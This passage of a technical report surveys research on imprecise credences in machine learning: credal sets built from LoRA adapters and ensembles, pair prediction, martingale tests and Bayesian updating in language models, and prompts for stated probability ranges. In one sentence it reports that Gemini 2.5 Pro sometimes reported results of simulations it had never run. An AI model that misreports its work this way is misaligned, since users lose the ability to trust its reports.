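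The choice between a mixture and a credal set also affects how much risk a system accepts. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses κ points, and declining to answer scores 0. A system that averages the three original models answers A if the average probability, 0.853, is at least κ/(1 + κ), so it answers when the penalty is at most about 5.8 points. A cautious system that applies the same test to the lower probability, 0.60, answers only when the penalty is at most 1.5 points.

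### Credal large language models

In *Credal Large Language Models*, Manchingal and colleagues applied interval dominance to three small open models from 2024. For each model and training data set, they trained five sets of LoRA matrices, called adapters. The adapters differed in size, learning rate, random seed and which parts of the network they modified, and each was trained on its own random resample of the data. They wanted to vary choices that the data don't settle. The experiment had no adapters that differed only in seed or only in data, so it can't show which of these differences mattered most.

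The simplest tests used two sets of 500 multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge, with four options each. The system applied the rule to the first token of the answer. For ARC-Challenge, it used the adapters trained on OpenBookQA. The last column of the table shows the same adapters' accuracy when the researchers averaged their predictions and kept the same number of questions, those with the lowest entropy.

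| Questions | Model | Committed | Accuracy when committed | Accuracy with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0% | 97.1% | 95.9% |
| OpenBookQA | Gemma 2 9B | 86.4% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| OpenBookQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 90.6% | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama 3.1 8B | 73.4% | 90.5% | 88.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma 2 9B | 88.2% | 93.4% | 92.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen2.5 7B | 89.2% | 91.7% | 90.8% |

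The largest difference between the last two columns is 1.7 percentage points, or about six questions. Treating the adapters as a credal set therefore had little effect on accuracy. Its practical advantage is that the rule determines how many questions to answer, whereas ranking questions by entropy requires someone to set a cutoff.

The rule still contains an implicit cutoff. On all but nine of 2,250 open-ended prompts in a separate test, it made the same decision as a rule that commits when the lower probability is at least 0.5. That cutoff is right if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, which may not be true in a given application.

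Manchingal and colleagues also checked whether the intervals matched the observed accuracy. They grouped the multiple-choice questions by the midpoint of the interval for the chosen answer. In 24 of 30 groups, the share of right answers fell inside the group's average interval. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the groups' intervals were 0.40 to 0.48 wide on average, and accuracy can easily fall inside intervals that wide.

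All six failures were cases of overconfidence. They included the most confident group in four of the six combinations of model and question set, and those four groups contained about half of all the questions. But the errors in those groups were small. For Qwen on ARC-Challenge, the average interval was 0.96 to 1.00 and the accuracy was 0.94.

To test how the system responds to bad evidence, the researchers replaced or altered the supporting fact supplied with each OpenBookQA question. The system's commitment rate fell from 87–92% to 65–71%, while the answers it still committed to were 89–96% accurate. The average number of options it returned rose from 1.1–1.2 to 1.8–2.2.

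Open-ended answers are harder because adapters can give the same answer in different words. For a question about what families make for Diwali, the adapters' probabilities for the first token "special" ranged from 0.03 to 0.94. Much of that spread came from differences in capitalization. After the system grouped complete answers by meaning, every adapter gave the same meaning a probability of at least 0.776, and the system committed to it. The width of an interval therefore depends on which answers the analyst counts as different.

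The system can't write out every possible answer, so it adds the probability of the unwritten ones to each meaning's upper bound. On CoQA, a set of questions about passages of text, replacing the passage reduced how often the systems committed to an answer from 31–48% to 4–8%. But the unwritten answers' average share of the probability rose from 0.36–0.51 to 0.73–0.88. So some of the caution came from each adapter spreading its own probability more widely, which can happen even when the adapters agree. The three systems still committed to 37 answers, of which only 11 were right.

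The adapters can also agree for reasons other than evidence. The Gemma system committed on 97% of 250 harmful requests, compared with 38% of ordinary requests, because safety training had made all the adapters refuse. The adapters also share a pretrained network, and members of LoRA ensembles tend to disagree much less than independently trained models do, so the ensemble's intervals are probably too narrow.

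### Other ways to build the set

*Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification* (Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, 2025) describes a credal wrapper, which takes the smallest and largest probability that the members give each answer and includes every distribution within those bounds. With two answers, this set equals the convex hull, but with three or more it can be larger. For the first row of the table of decision rules, the wrapper's set includes the distribution 0.36, 0.40, 0.24, which gives B the highest probability even though no weighted average of the two predictors does.

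The wrapper also produces a single prediction, called the intersection probability. To compute it, the wrapper adds the same fraction of each interval's width to that interval's lower bound, choosing the fraction so that the results sum to 1. In the three-model example, this gives A a probability of 0.795, compared with 0.853 from ordinary averaging and 0.944 from geometric pooling.

Wang and colleagues then trained a single network to reproduce the wrapper's intervals for an ensemble of five networks. Because the single network learns from those intervals, it avoids the problem that Bengs and colleagues identified with scoring second-order reports against single outcomes. However, it learns how much those five networks would disagree.

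Credal deep ensembles instead train each network to predict probability intervals from ordinary labeled data. In the tests in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, the intervals shrank almost to single points because the training loss pushes the lower and upper probabilities together.

That paper proposes a more principled way to decide which models belong in the set. It defines a model's relative likelihood as the likelihood it gives the training data divided by that of the best-fitting model:

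γ(h) = L(h) / L(best model)

The set contains every model whose relative likelihood γ is at least some threshold α. Suppose a coin lands heads six times in ten. The best-fitting chance of heads is 0.6, and a fair coin has a relative likelihood of 0.82. The fair coin is therefore in the set if α is 0.8 but not if α is 0.9.

Ordinary ensembles approximate such a set poorly because their members tend to cluster around the best fit. The proposed method starts each network with a strong bias toward a different answer and stops training it when its relative likelihood reaches a chosen value. Lowering α makes the sets more likely to contain the true distribution, which the researchers estimated from many human labels for each item. But it can also make the sets less useful for other purposes. When networks trained on photographs were used to detect images of house numbers, the AUROC fell from 0.948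 with α = 1 to 0.582 with α = 0.2.

Taken literally, this criterion would exclude almost every language model. With a threshold of 0.1, a model's total loss over the training data can exceed the best model's by only 3.3 bits. Two models trained on a trillion tokens from different seeds would almost certainly differ by more than that. An analyst would have to use a looser standard, and the likelihood alone doesn't determine how loose it should be.

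*Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) builds a credal set from a single trained model. The method adds the same constant to the model's raw score for one answer on every input. It finds the largest increase and decrease that keep the relative likelihood above α, and uses the resulting probabilities as the upper and lower bounds. This requires no retraining, so Hofman and colleagues could apply it to large pretrained models such as CLIP, which matches images with text. Ensembles were slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images but took much longer to train.

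For this report's purposes, the method has a serious limitation that follows from its formula. If the model gives an answer a probability of p, shifting the score by t changes it to

peᵗ / (peᵗ + 1 − p)

which depends only on p and t. Suppose the likelihood threshold allows a shift of 0.5 in either direction. Every question on which the model gives that answer 0.90 then gets an interval of 0.845 to 0.937, whether the model has seen much or little relevant evidence. The intervals may be useful, but they can't distinguish between questions that have the same output distribution.

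### Comparing the two readings on the same predictions

The same ensemble members can form a mixture or a credal set, so researchers can test which gives more useful measures of uncertainty. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* made this comparison with six kinds of image classifier, each trained ten times per setting. For each input, it calculated three measures of uncertainty for both the mixture and the credal set.

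The table shows average results on two of the tests. In the first, the system declined to classify the medical images with the highest uncertainty, and the score summarizes its accuracy on the remaining images as it declined more. In the second, it used uncertainty to distinguish photos of house numbers from the kinds of photo it had trained on, and the score is the AUROC.

| Reading | Measure | Medical images | House numbers |
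|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Mutual information | 0.9602 | 0.7657 |
| Equal weights | Label-wise variance | 0.9625 | 0.7694 |
| Equal weights | Wasserstein distance | 0.9633 | 0.8174 |
| Credal set | Generalized Hartley | 0.9633 | 0.8303 |
| Credal set | Entropy difference | 0.9594 | 0.7797 |
| Credal set | Maximum mean imprecision | 0.9633 | 0.8038 |

Neither reading was better throughout. In the main experiments, Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the members' predictions lie from a central one, had the most statistically significant wins on all four tests of declining to answer. It never led by more than 0.0003 in average score. The generalized Hartley measure, which equals the width of the interval when there are two answers, had the most wins on all four tests of detecting unfamiliar images.

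The choice of measure mattered more than the choice of reading. On house numbers, scores varied by about 0.05 among the measures for each reading, but the best scores for the two readings differed by only 0.013. The entropy difference, which subtracts the smallest entropy in the set from the largest, did poorly on most tests, perhaps because it ignores much of a set's shape. With two possible answers, it is 1 bit whether the probability of one answer ranges from 0.5 to 1 or from 0 to 1.

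These tests used image classifiers, so the rankings may differ for language models. A better score also wouldn't show which reading describes the model's beliefs, because the experimenters calculated every measure from the same predictions.

### Whether the model holds the set

Imprecise credences are hard to infer from an ensemble mainly because the intervals depend on how the analyst builds them. Adding members to a credal set can widen its intervals but never narrow them, whereas adding members to a mixture usually makes its average more stable. When Manchingal and colleagues increased the number of Llama adapters from two to five, commitment at the first token fell from 38.6% to 26.6% on the same 500 questions.

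Suppose the possible answers are A and B, and 1% of training runs would produce a model that favors B. An ensemble of five has a 5% chance of including at least one model that favors B, while an ensemble of 500 has a 99% chance. Whether the system commits to A would therefore depend largely on the analyst's computing budget, even with the same original model and training data.

The construction rule can matter just as much. The table applies two rules to the earlier records of eight successes in eight trials and 900 in 1,000. Walley's intervals give probabilities for the next trial, while the relative-likelihood intervals contain the chances of success that fit the data well enough.

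| Rule | 8 successes in 8 trials | 900 successes in 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Walley's model, s = 2 | 0.800 to 1.000 | 0.898 to 0.900 |
| Relative likelihood, α = 0.5 | 0.917 to 1.000 | 0.888 to 0.911 |
| Relative likelihood, α = 0.1 | 0.750 to 1.000 | 0.878 to 0.919 |

With 1,000 trials, the interval for α = 0.1 is about 20 times as wide as Walley's. At the earlier tolerance of 0.01, the credence would no longer count as effectively precise under either likelihood threshold.

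An analyst can even construct a credal set for an agent whose credences are precise by design. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2025) converts the predictions of several kinds of model into credal sets to score them on one scale. Some of these models are Bayesian networks, whose posteriors supply weights that the conversion discards. Discarding the weights may be reasonable for scoring, but it doesn't make the network's credences imprecise.

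Defenders of credal ensembles can reply that the set is meant to describe what the evidence supports. Manchingal and colleagues present their five adapters as a sensitivity analysis of training choices that the data don't settle. They decline to weight the adapters because the evidence doesn't determine the weights. On this view, it doesn't matter whether any single adapter has imprecise credences.

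This is a good reply, but the credal set describes how confident someone is entitled to be, given the data and a certain range of models. Whether a particular model has precise credences depends on that model's own predictions, updates and choices. A forecaster whose evidence supports only a range of 0.60 to 0.99 could still have a credence of exactly 0.99. She would be overconfident, but her credence would be precise.

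The set is incomplete even as a description of the evidence. The five adapters show how the answer varies with some fine-tuning choices, but not how it varies with the pretrained network, which they all share. Sub-models extracted from one network would have a similar limitation, since their range depends on how the analyst searched for them.

It also matters which system is supposed to hold the belief. Someone who uses only one of the five adapters gets the same answers whether or not the other four exist. A system that applies interval dominance to all five decides according to a credal set, but only because its designers programmed it to.

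To connect the set to a single model's beliefs, researchers could look for pairs of questions on which that model gives the same output probability but the ensemble's intervals differ in width. They could then test whether the model changes its answer more readily, declines more bets or states a wider range on the questions with wide intervals. If it behaved the same on both kinds of question, the intervals would describe the ensemble but provide no further evidence about that model's beliefs.

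## Testing joint predictions and responses to evidence

Agents who agree on the probability of one event may disagree on the probability of another. Suppose three Bayesians are watching a machine that either succeeds or fails on each trial, and all three give the next trial a 0.90 chance of success. Each has their own Beta(*a*, *b*) prior, which works like a record of *a* earlier successes and *b* earlier failures. The probability of success is *a*/(*a* + *b*), which falls to *a*/(*a* + *b* + 1) after one failure.

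| Prior | Next trial succeeds | After one success | After one failure | Next two trials both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(900, 100) | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.899 | 1.0% |
| Beta(9, 1) | 0.900 | 0.909 | 0.818 | 1.8% |
| Beta(0.9, 0.1) | 0.900 | 0.950 | 0.450 | 5.5% |

One failure barely changes the first Bayesian's probability but halves the third's. The last column shows the same difference without any new evidence. If the chance of success were known to be 0.9, the probability of two failures in a row would be 1.0%. Anything above that comes from uncertainty about the chance, because a first failure then makes a second more likely. An experimenter can therefore measure resilience by showing the believer a failure and asking for the probability again, or by asking in advance how likely both trials are to fail.

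### Training a model on two answers

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned this idea into a training method. They collect two independent answers to each input, such as labels from two people who looked at the same photograph. The model predicts the first answer from the input, then predicts the second from the input and the first answer, with ordinary log loss on both. If the model already has the right probabilities for that input, the first answer can't improve its second prediction, because the answers are independent. If it doesn't, the first answer is a useful clue. Johnson and colleagues call using the clue "cheating" and measure it by

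V(y | x) = p(y | x) × [p(y | y, x) − p(y | x)]

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the first answer is y, and p(y | y, x) is the probability that the second answer is y when the first was also y. For the Beta(9, 1) prior, V is 0.9 × (0.909 − 0.900), or about 0.008, which is the variance of the chance of success under that prior. V is 0.00009 for Beta(900, 100) and 0.045 for Beta(0.9, 0.1).

Johnson and colleagues prove that if the predictions for pairs are calibrated, V equals the average squared gap between the model's probability and the true one across inputs that the model treats alike. They assume nothing about how the true probabilities depend on the input. They also show that at least 95% of these inputs have a true probability within √(V/0.05) of the model's. That distance is 0.04 when V is 0.00009 but 0.40 when V is 0.008, so the bound is only useful when V is very small.

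They tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs each labeled by more than 50 people. An ensemble of eight networks predicted an average squared error of 0.014, but its actual error was 0.053. The better of two pair-trained models predicted 0.054, and its actual error was 0.052. They then made the task harder by adding classes and scrambling the central pixels of each image. The ensemble still predicted 0.014, but its error rose to 0.148. The pair-trained model predicted 0.153, and its error was 0.150. Pair training can therefore reveal error that disagreement within an ensemble can't, because the ensemble's members share it.

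The method also works for text, where a low probability may only mean that there are many good ways to answer. Johnson and colleagues trained a language model with 19 million parameters on requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π", paired with true replies that varied in wording and content. For each reply the model generated, they computed the ratio p(y | x) / p(y | y, x), which compares the reply's probability before and after it is added to the input as another answer. If the probability is 0.05 in both cases, the ratio is 1, which indicates that the model is not missing information it needs to answer. If the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.50, the ratio is 0.1, and the theory allows up to 90% of replies with that ratio to be false. The measured share of false replies was usually slightly below this limit. But some ratios were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model,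 and a few exceeded 10,000 when the first answer was malformed.

### Why one answer per input is not enough

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) uses X-rays to explain why a second answer is needed. A model gives every scan in some group a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. Every scan in the group may be ambiguous, or half may clearly show that a cast is needed and the other half that it isn't, with the model unable to tell them apart. With one doctor's label per scan, half the labels are "cast" in either case. With two independent labels, the doctors disagree about half of the ambiguous scans but none of the clear ones.

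Copying the single label to make a pair doesn't help. *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) extends pair prediction to numerical outputs and proves that a model trained on each answer twice recovers only its total uncertainty. In the opening example, such a model would learn that the second result always repeats the first, so V would be 0.9 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.09 for all three priors.

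Pair prediction adds no information when a question has one correct answer. Two independent experts who know the answer will both give it, so V always equals p(1 − p), which depends only on the original probability. For "Which element has atomic number 26?", the model's spread over answers reflects only its ignorance. Pair prediction helps when good answers can differ, as in most running text, but ordinary training text rarely contains two independent continuations of the same passage.

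### Checking a reported spread

Many systems, including ensembles and Bayesian networks, already report a spread of probabilities, and paired answers can be used to check it. Ahdritz and colleagues call a predictor higher-order calibrated if, among all the inputs for which it reports a given second-order distribution, the true probabilities follow that distribution. The true probabilities can't be observed, so the researchers define a series of weaker standards that use k independent answers per input. With k = 1 the standard is ordinary calibration, and as k grows it approaches higher-order calibration.

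Two answers per question are enough to check the mean and variance of the reported distribution, but not its shape. For example, someone who thinks the chance of success is equally likely to be 0.81 or 0.99 has almost the same mean and variance as someone with a Beta(9, 1) prior. They nearly agree about the next two trials, but after two failures the first gives a third failure a probability of 0.19 and the second gives it 0.25. Checking finer details quickly takes much more data. With k answers per question, the amount one procedure needs grows like the number of possible answers raised to the power k.

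*The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) works out how many pairs the check needs when there are two possible answers. The method adds a little random noise to the reported mean and variance, then estimates the calibration error of the noisy reports. The uncertainty in the estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n pairs, so halving it takes about four times as many pairs. The same data can be used to correct the reported variance.

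*Can we trust our models?* proposes a standard called epistemic calibration that needs only one answer per input. A predictor meets it if, among inputs that receive the same second-order distribution, the observed frequency equals that distribution's mean. The paper's impossibility theorem shows that, for such a predictor, the spread of the distribution gives no information about a single outcome beyond what the mean gives. The spread still matters for pairs of outcomes, as the last column of the opening table shows.

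The paper's error measure compares the reported variance with the average squared distance between the reported probabilities and the observed frequency. If the reported distribution has mean m and variance v, and the observed frequency is r, the average squared distance is (r − m)² + v. Subtracting the reported variance leaves (r − m)², so a predictor with the right mean gets a perfect score however wrong its spread is. If the machine succeeds in 90% of trials, all three priors in the example pass. The measure can still detect one kind of failure that ordinary calibration misses. If a predictor gives 0.90 to two equal-sized groups of inputs but with different spreads, and one group succeeds 80% of the time and the other 100%, it is calibrated overall but fails this test.

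Single answers can also be used to adjust an ensemble's spread. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) rescales each member's temperature by one constant and the differences between members' raw scores by another. It chooses the constants that give the averaged prediction the lowest log loss, which reduced the loss by up to 15% in text classification. In the earlier example, three models gave an answer probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.60, which average 0.853. Doubling the raw-score differences lowers the average to 0.70, and removing them raises it to 0.944. Because the procedure selects a spread for its effect on the average, the improved predictions don't show that the spread is right.

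### Putting an answer back into the prompt

Most users can't retrain a deployed model on pairs, but they can sample an answer, add it to the prompt as one answer to the question, and ask the question again. Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) develop this approach, iterative prompting, in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*. Multiplying the probabilities of successive answers gives a joint distribution over them. If the true answers are independent, any dependence in the model's joint distribution is an error, and the mutual information between the answers gives a lower bound on how far that distribution is from the true one.

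Suppose a model gives answers A and B equal probability. If the probabilities stay equal when either answer is added to the prompt, the mutual information between the first and second answers is zero, and both answers may well be acceptable. If adding A raises the probability of A to 0.9, and adding B does the same for B, the mutual information is 0.53 bits. The entropy of the first answer is 1 bit in both cases. Yadkori and colleagues found that repeating a wrong answer many times in the prompt had little effect when the model had learned the right one, but could greatly raise the wrong answer's probability when the model was uncertain. Their method was especially useful when the test set included questions with many correct answers.

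However, the method assumes that the model treats the inserted answer as it would treat an independent expert's. A pair-trained model has learned to do this from real pairs, but an ordinary chatbot may repeat the answer because it tends to copy text from its prompt or agree with the user. Results from the similar copying test described earlier depended heavily on the prompt's format. Dependence between answers may therefore reflect the prompt's wording more than the model's knowledge.

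### The martingale test

Resilience describes how far a believer's probability moves after she sees evidence. Coherence requires that these movements cancel out on average. If a believer at 0.9 expected her probability to fall to 0.85, she should already have lowered it. The Bayesian with the Beta(9, 1) prior has a 0.9 probability of moving to 0.909 and a 0.1 probability of moving to 0.818, and 0.9 × 0.909 + 0.1 × 0.818 = 0.900. Her probabilities form a martingale, a sequence whose expected future value always equals its current value.

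In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) used this property to test whether models learn from examples in a prompt as a Bayesian would. They gave each model a series of random outcomes and had it generate more, adding each new outcome to the prompt before generating the next. They then checked whether its average prediction drifted by more than a Bayesian reference model's would.

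In one test by Falck and colleagues, models saw 50 outcomes with two possible values. Most passed when they generated 25 more, although GPT-4 often failed. Deviations became more frequent when they generated 100. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on a simple medical task written in words. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They tested models from 2024 and earlier on artificial tasks, so the conclusion may not hold for current models or ordinary questions.

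Generated sequences also contain information that a single prediction lacks. If the Bayesian with the Beta(900, 100) prior imagined many long sequences of trials, the success rate would be between 0.88 and 0.92 in about 95% of them. With the Beta(0.9, 0.1) prior, the success rate would be above 0.99 in about 62% of the sequences and below 0.50 in about 8%. Falck and colleagues measured how quickly this spread shrank as they put more real data in the prompt. For Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, it shrank more slowly than the Bayesian rate. Mistral 7B and the largest GPT-3 model were closer to that rate.

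Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions by having a model answer the same question repeatedly in one output. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting five independently sampled answers in the prompt removed most of the drift. The researchers suggest that the model has a coherent belief that takes a few steps to reach.

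On a set of common-sense questions, Kim and colleagues found that the settled probabilities favored the right answer 50% of the time without the sampled answers, compared with 78% when the model answered directly. So the probabilities can settle on something worse than the model's first answer. They also point out that a stable average is necessary for a martingale but doesn't prove that the sequence is one. A model that ignored its earlier answers and always gave the same probabilities would produce a true martingale without learning anything.

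### Do models update by Bayes' theorem?

Another way to test coherence is to compare a model's updates with its own judgments of the evidence. By Bayes' theorem, evidence should multiply the odds between two hypotheses by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one than under the other. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, used separate prompts to measure the likelihoods and the odds before and after the evidence. One set of prompts asked for a favorite novelist before and after a remark about the speaker's taste in books.

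In tests of pretrained models with up to about 14 billion parameters, the correlation between expected and actual updates, on a logarithmic scale, rose with size, from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model. But all the models updated too little. The fitted slope for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.46, so evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 16 would typically multiply them by about 3.5. The correlation doesn't reflect this shortfall, because a model that made exactly half of every required logarithmic update would still have a correlation of 1.

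Imprecision doesn't explain the weak updates either. Suppose an agent's credal set gives a hypothesis probabilities from 0.2 to 0.8, and the evidence is 16 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, according to every function in the set. Updating then multiplies the odds by the full 16 in each function, so the new range is 0.80 to 0.98.

Recent models do much better when they can reason first. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models made-up laboratory results and asked which of eight invented proteins had produced them. The prompt supplied the prior probabilities and the rules for computing likelihoods. Without written reasoning, models gave the right protein a final probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian would. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini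 2.5 Pro sometimes reported results of simulations it had never run, but it matched the ideal once it could run Python code.

Because the prompt supplied the probabilities, this experiment mainly shows that the models can apply Bayes' theorem. A second task, an animal guessing game, came closer to testing the models' own beliefs by comparing their updates with the likelihoods they gave. Reasoning helped here too, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

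Training can also teach Bayesian behavior directly. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of Gemma 2 9B that recommended flights to users with unknown preferences. The version trained on an ideal Bayesian assistant's recommendations agreed with that assistant 84% of the time, while the version trained on the users' actual choices agreed with it 69% of the time.

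Tsvilodub and colleagues then used probes to recover Bayesian beliefs about the user from the models' middle layers, with more accurate results in the first version. Injecting a different belief into those layers somewhat changed the recommendations. These results are better evidence than behavior alone that one probability function guides the model's choices, but they cover only one narrow task that the model was specially trained to do.

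### Incoherence and imprecision

Models still fail simple coherence tests, but these failures don't necessarily show that their credences are imprecise. Filbry and colleagues looked for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that an agent would accept given its own probabilities but that are certain to lose money. They asked models about future events and checked whether the answers followed three rules: equivalent descriptions get the same probability, the probabilities of exclusive and exhaustive outcomes sum to 1, and a broader event is never less probable than a narrower one it includes.

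When each question had its own conversation, almost every combination of model and rule had violations in more than half of the scenarios. When all the questions were in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro violated the rules in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30. A model's answers can therefore be nearly coherent within one conversation but not across separate ones, though the models may have adjusted later answers in the shared conversation to fit the earlier ones they could see.

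Some violations of the probability axioms would be harmless if the numbers were bounds. Suppose an agent gives three exclusive and exhaustive outcomes probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which sum to 0.8. If these are the agent's fair prices for tickets that each pay 1 if their outcome occurs, they allow a Dutch book, because the agent would sell all three tickets for 0.8 and have to pay out 1. If they are lower probabilities, they are only the most the agent would pay for each ticket, and the agent would ask more to sell. Sums consistently below 1 could therefore come from a credal set, and sums consistently above 1 could too if the agent reports upper probabilities.

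A credal set can't explain violations of the other two rules. If a model gives a film a 60% chance of a rating of 95 or more but a 50% chance of 90 or more, those numbers can't both be lower probabilities or both be upper probabilities from the same set. Every probability function in the set gives the broader event at least as much probability, so the lower and upper probabilities do too. The same argument applies to equivalent descriptions of an event.

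A defender of the credal reading could say that the model uses a different probability function from its set in each conversation. This would explain why its answers are nearly coherent within a conversation but conflict across conversations. But if the model picks each function with a stable frequency, those frequencies act as weights, and the set becomes hard to distinguish from a second-order distribution. Random noise around a single probability function would also explain much of the pattern.

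Researchers also have to test coherence separately from the link between beliefs and choices. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) checks whether models' stated beliefs satisfy the law of iterated expectation, the averaging rule behind the martingale test. A decision maker can truthfully report beliefs that fail such a test and still act on them, as the paper notes. Failure is evidence against the agent having a single probability function, but it doesn't by itself show that the agent has a credal set.

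### Passing with a wide prior

All three Bayesians in the opening example would pass every coherence test in this section. The one with the Beta(0.9, 0.1) prior sharply revises her prediction after the first failure, and her predictions for successive trials are strongly dependent, but her credences are precise because she has a single prior. Pair prediction, iterative prompting and generated sequences all measure spread within one joint distribution, so they can't distinguish a credal set from a wide prior.

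A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti generalizes this point. If a system's predictions for an unlimited series of outcomes come from one joint distribution and don't depend on the order of the outcomes, they are exactly those of a Bayesian with one prior over the underlying chances. Passing the tests is therefore evidence that the system behaves like a precise believer over the range tested. It doesn't prove that the system is one, since an agent that used Walley's model for two possible outcomes and always reported the midpoint would also pass.

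Language models don't necessarily have precise credences just because their weights define a single probability distribution over all texts. Filbry and colleagues found conflicting answers in separate conversations, which shows that such a distribution doesn't make a model's credences in propositions coherent.

The same limit applies to the earlier proposal to compare questions with the same output probability but credal intervals of different widths, because a precise Bayesian would also change her mind more readily where she had less evidence.

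### Dilation and belief inertia

One effect of evidence that is specific to credal sets is dilation, in which learning something widens the range of probabilities. The philosopher Roger White described a well-known case in 2010. Suppose an agent knows that a coin is fair but knows almost nothing about some proposition, and its credal set gives the proposition probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9. Someone who knows whether the proposition is true writes the correct word, "true" or "false", on the heads side of the coin and the other word on the tails side, then hides which side is heads. After the toss, the agent sees only that the word facing up is "true".

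The coin has then landed heads if and only if the proposition is true. If a function in the set gives the proposition a probability of x, its new probability for heads is

0.5x / (0.5x + 0.5(1 − x)) = x

The agent's probability for heads was exactly 0.5, but now it ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. If the word had been "false", the new probability would have been 1 − x, with the same range. The agent could therefore have known in advance that looking at the coin would make its credence imprecise. White considers this an objection to imprecise credence. Defenders of imprecise credence reply that the coin is now tied to a question about which the agent has little evidence.

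For a precise Bayesian who gives the proposition a probability of 0.7, the probability of heads moves to 0.7 or 0.3, depending on the word. Each word is equally likely, so the average is still 0.5. An agent who announced lower probabilities would instead go from 0.5 to 0.1 whichever word appeared. This would fail the martingale test, but unlike with ordinary noise, we could predict the direction and size of the failure from the credal set.

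A widening range doesn't by itself show dilation, because a precise believer's second-order distribution can widen too. With the Beta(9, 1) prior, a surprising failure raises the standard deviation of the chance of success from 0.09 to 0.11. In White's case, the members of a weighted ensemble would all give heads 0.5 before the word appeared and could disagree widely afterward. But if their average for the proposition was 0.5, their average for heads would stay at 0.5, and a system that acted on the average would still buy or sell a ticket on heads at that price. After the word appeared, an agent with the credal set would pay at most 0.1 for the ticket and ask at least 0.9 to sell it. A good test would therefore measure the gap between the two prices. A control could replace the obscure proposition with the result of a second fair coin, which should produce no gap.

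The other effect is belief inertia, in which a range that starts at 0 to 1 never narrows, whatever the evidence. It occurs when a credal set contains priors of unlimited strength. After the 900 successes in 1,000 trials, a prior that starts at 0.01 and is as strong as a million earlier observations still gives the next success a probability of only 0.011, while an equally strong prior that starts at 0.99 gives it 0.990. Even more extreme priors keep the range at 0 to 1. Walley's model avoids this by fixing the strength s, so its range shrinks to 0.002 after the same trials. A range that narrows with evidence is therefore compatible with a credal set.

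Inertia would also be hard to distinguish from a failure to use the evidence at all. To show inertia, the model would have to keep a maximal range for one question while using the same trials to answer others, such as how many trials succeeded.

No one appears to have tested large language models for dilation or belief inertia. Researchers have studied how models' stated ranges change as a prompt includes more examples, but a precise Bayesian could state ranges that narrow in the same way.

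## Asking a model to state a probability range

The simplest way to look for an imprecise credence in a model is to ask it for a probability range. An answer such as "between 0.6 and 0.9" describes the model's credence as imprecise, but the answer is itself an output, and a credal set is only one possible explanation for it.

### Four prompts

In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) wrote four prompts for asking a model to state a probability range. Each prompt includes a question and a list of candidate answers. If the question is open-ended, a model writes the list first.

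One method is to ask the model for the most it would pay for a ticket that returns $1 if a given answer is correct and nothing otherwise. The prices for all the answers must sum to exactly $1 and none can be negative, so a program repeats the prompt until both conditions are met. The entropy of the prices then measures how ambiguous the question is.

Another prompt instructs the model to give each answer a lower probability, the smallest value it considers plausible, and an upper probability, the largest it considers defensible. The lower probabilities must sum to at most 1. In theory the upper ones must sum to at least 1, but the program doesn't check this because the score for the whole list doesn't use them.

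A different approach collects single probabilities from several models, or from several runs of one model, and takes the smallest and largest for each answer. This resembles the credal sets built from adapters, except that the models state the probabilities.

The last prompt asks the model to rate, from 0 to 1, how possible each answer is and how possible it is that some unlisted answer is right. These values don't have to sum to 1, so several answers can be fully possible at once. The program rescales the values so that the highest is 1, then uses the second-highest rescaled value as the measure of imprecision. If a model gives its two leading answers 0.9 and 0.45, the measure is 0.5.

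For a stated range, the imprecision about one answer is the width of its range. For the whole list it is

1 − Σ lower(a)

where the sum runs over the answers. If the lower probabilities are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the score is 0.2, which is the probability that the model hasn't committed to any particular answer. The score is an upper bound on a more exact measure, the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any group of answers. The bound can be loose. Suppose three predictors each rule out a different one of three answers and split their probability evenly between the other two. Every lower probability is 0, so the score is 1, but no group's probability varies by more than 0.5.

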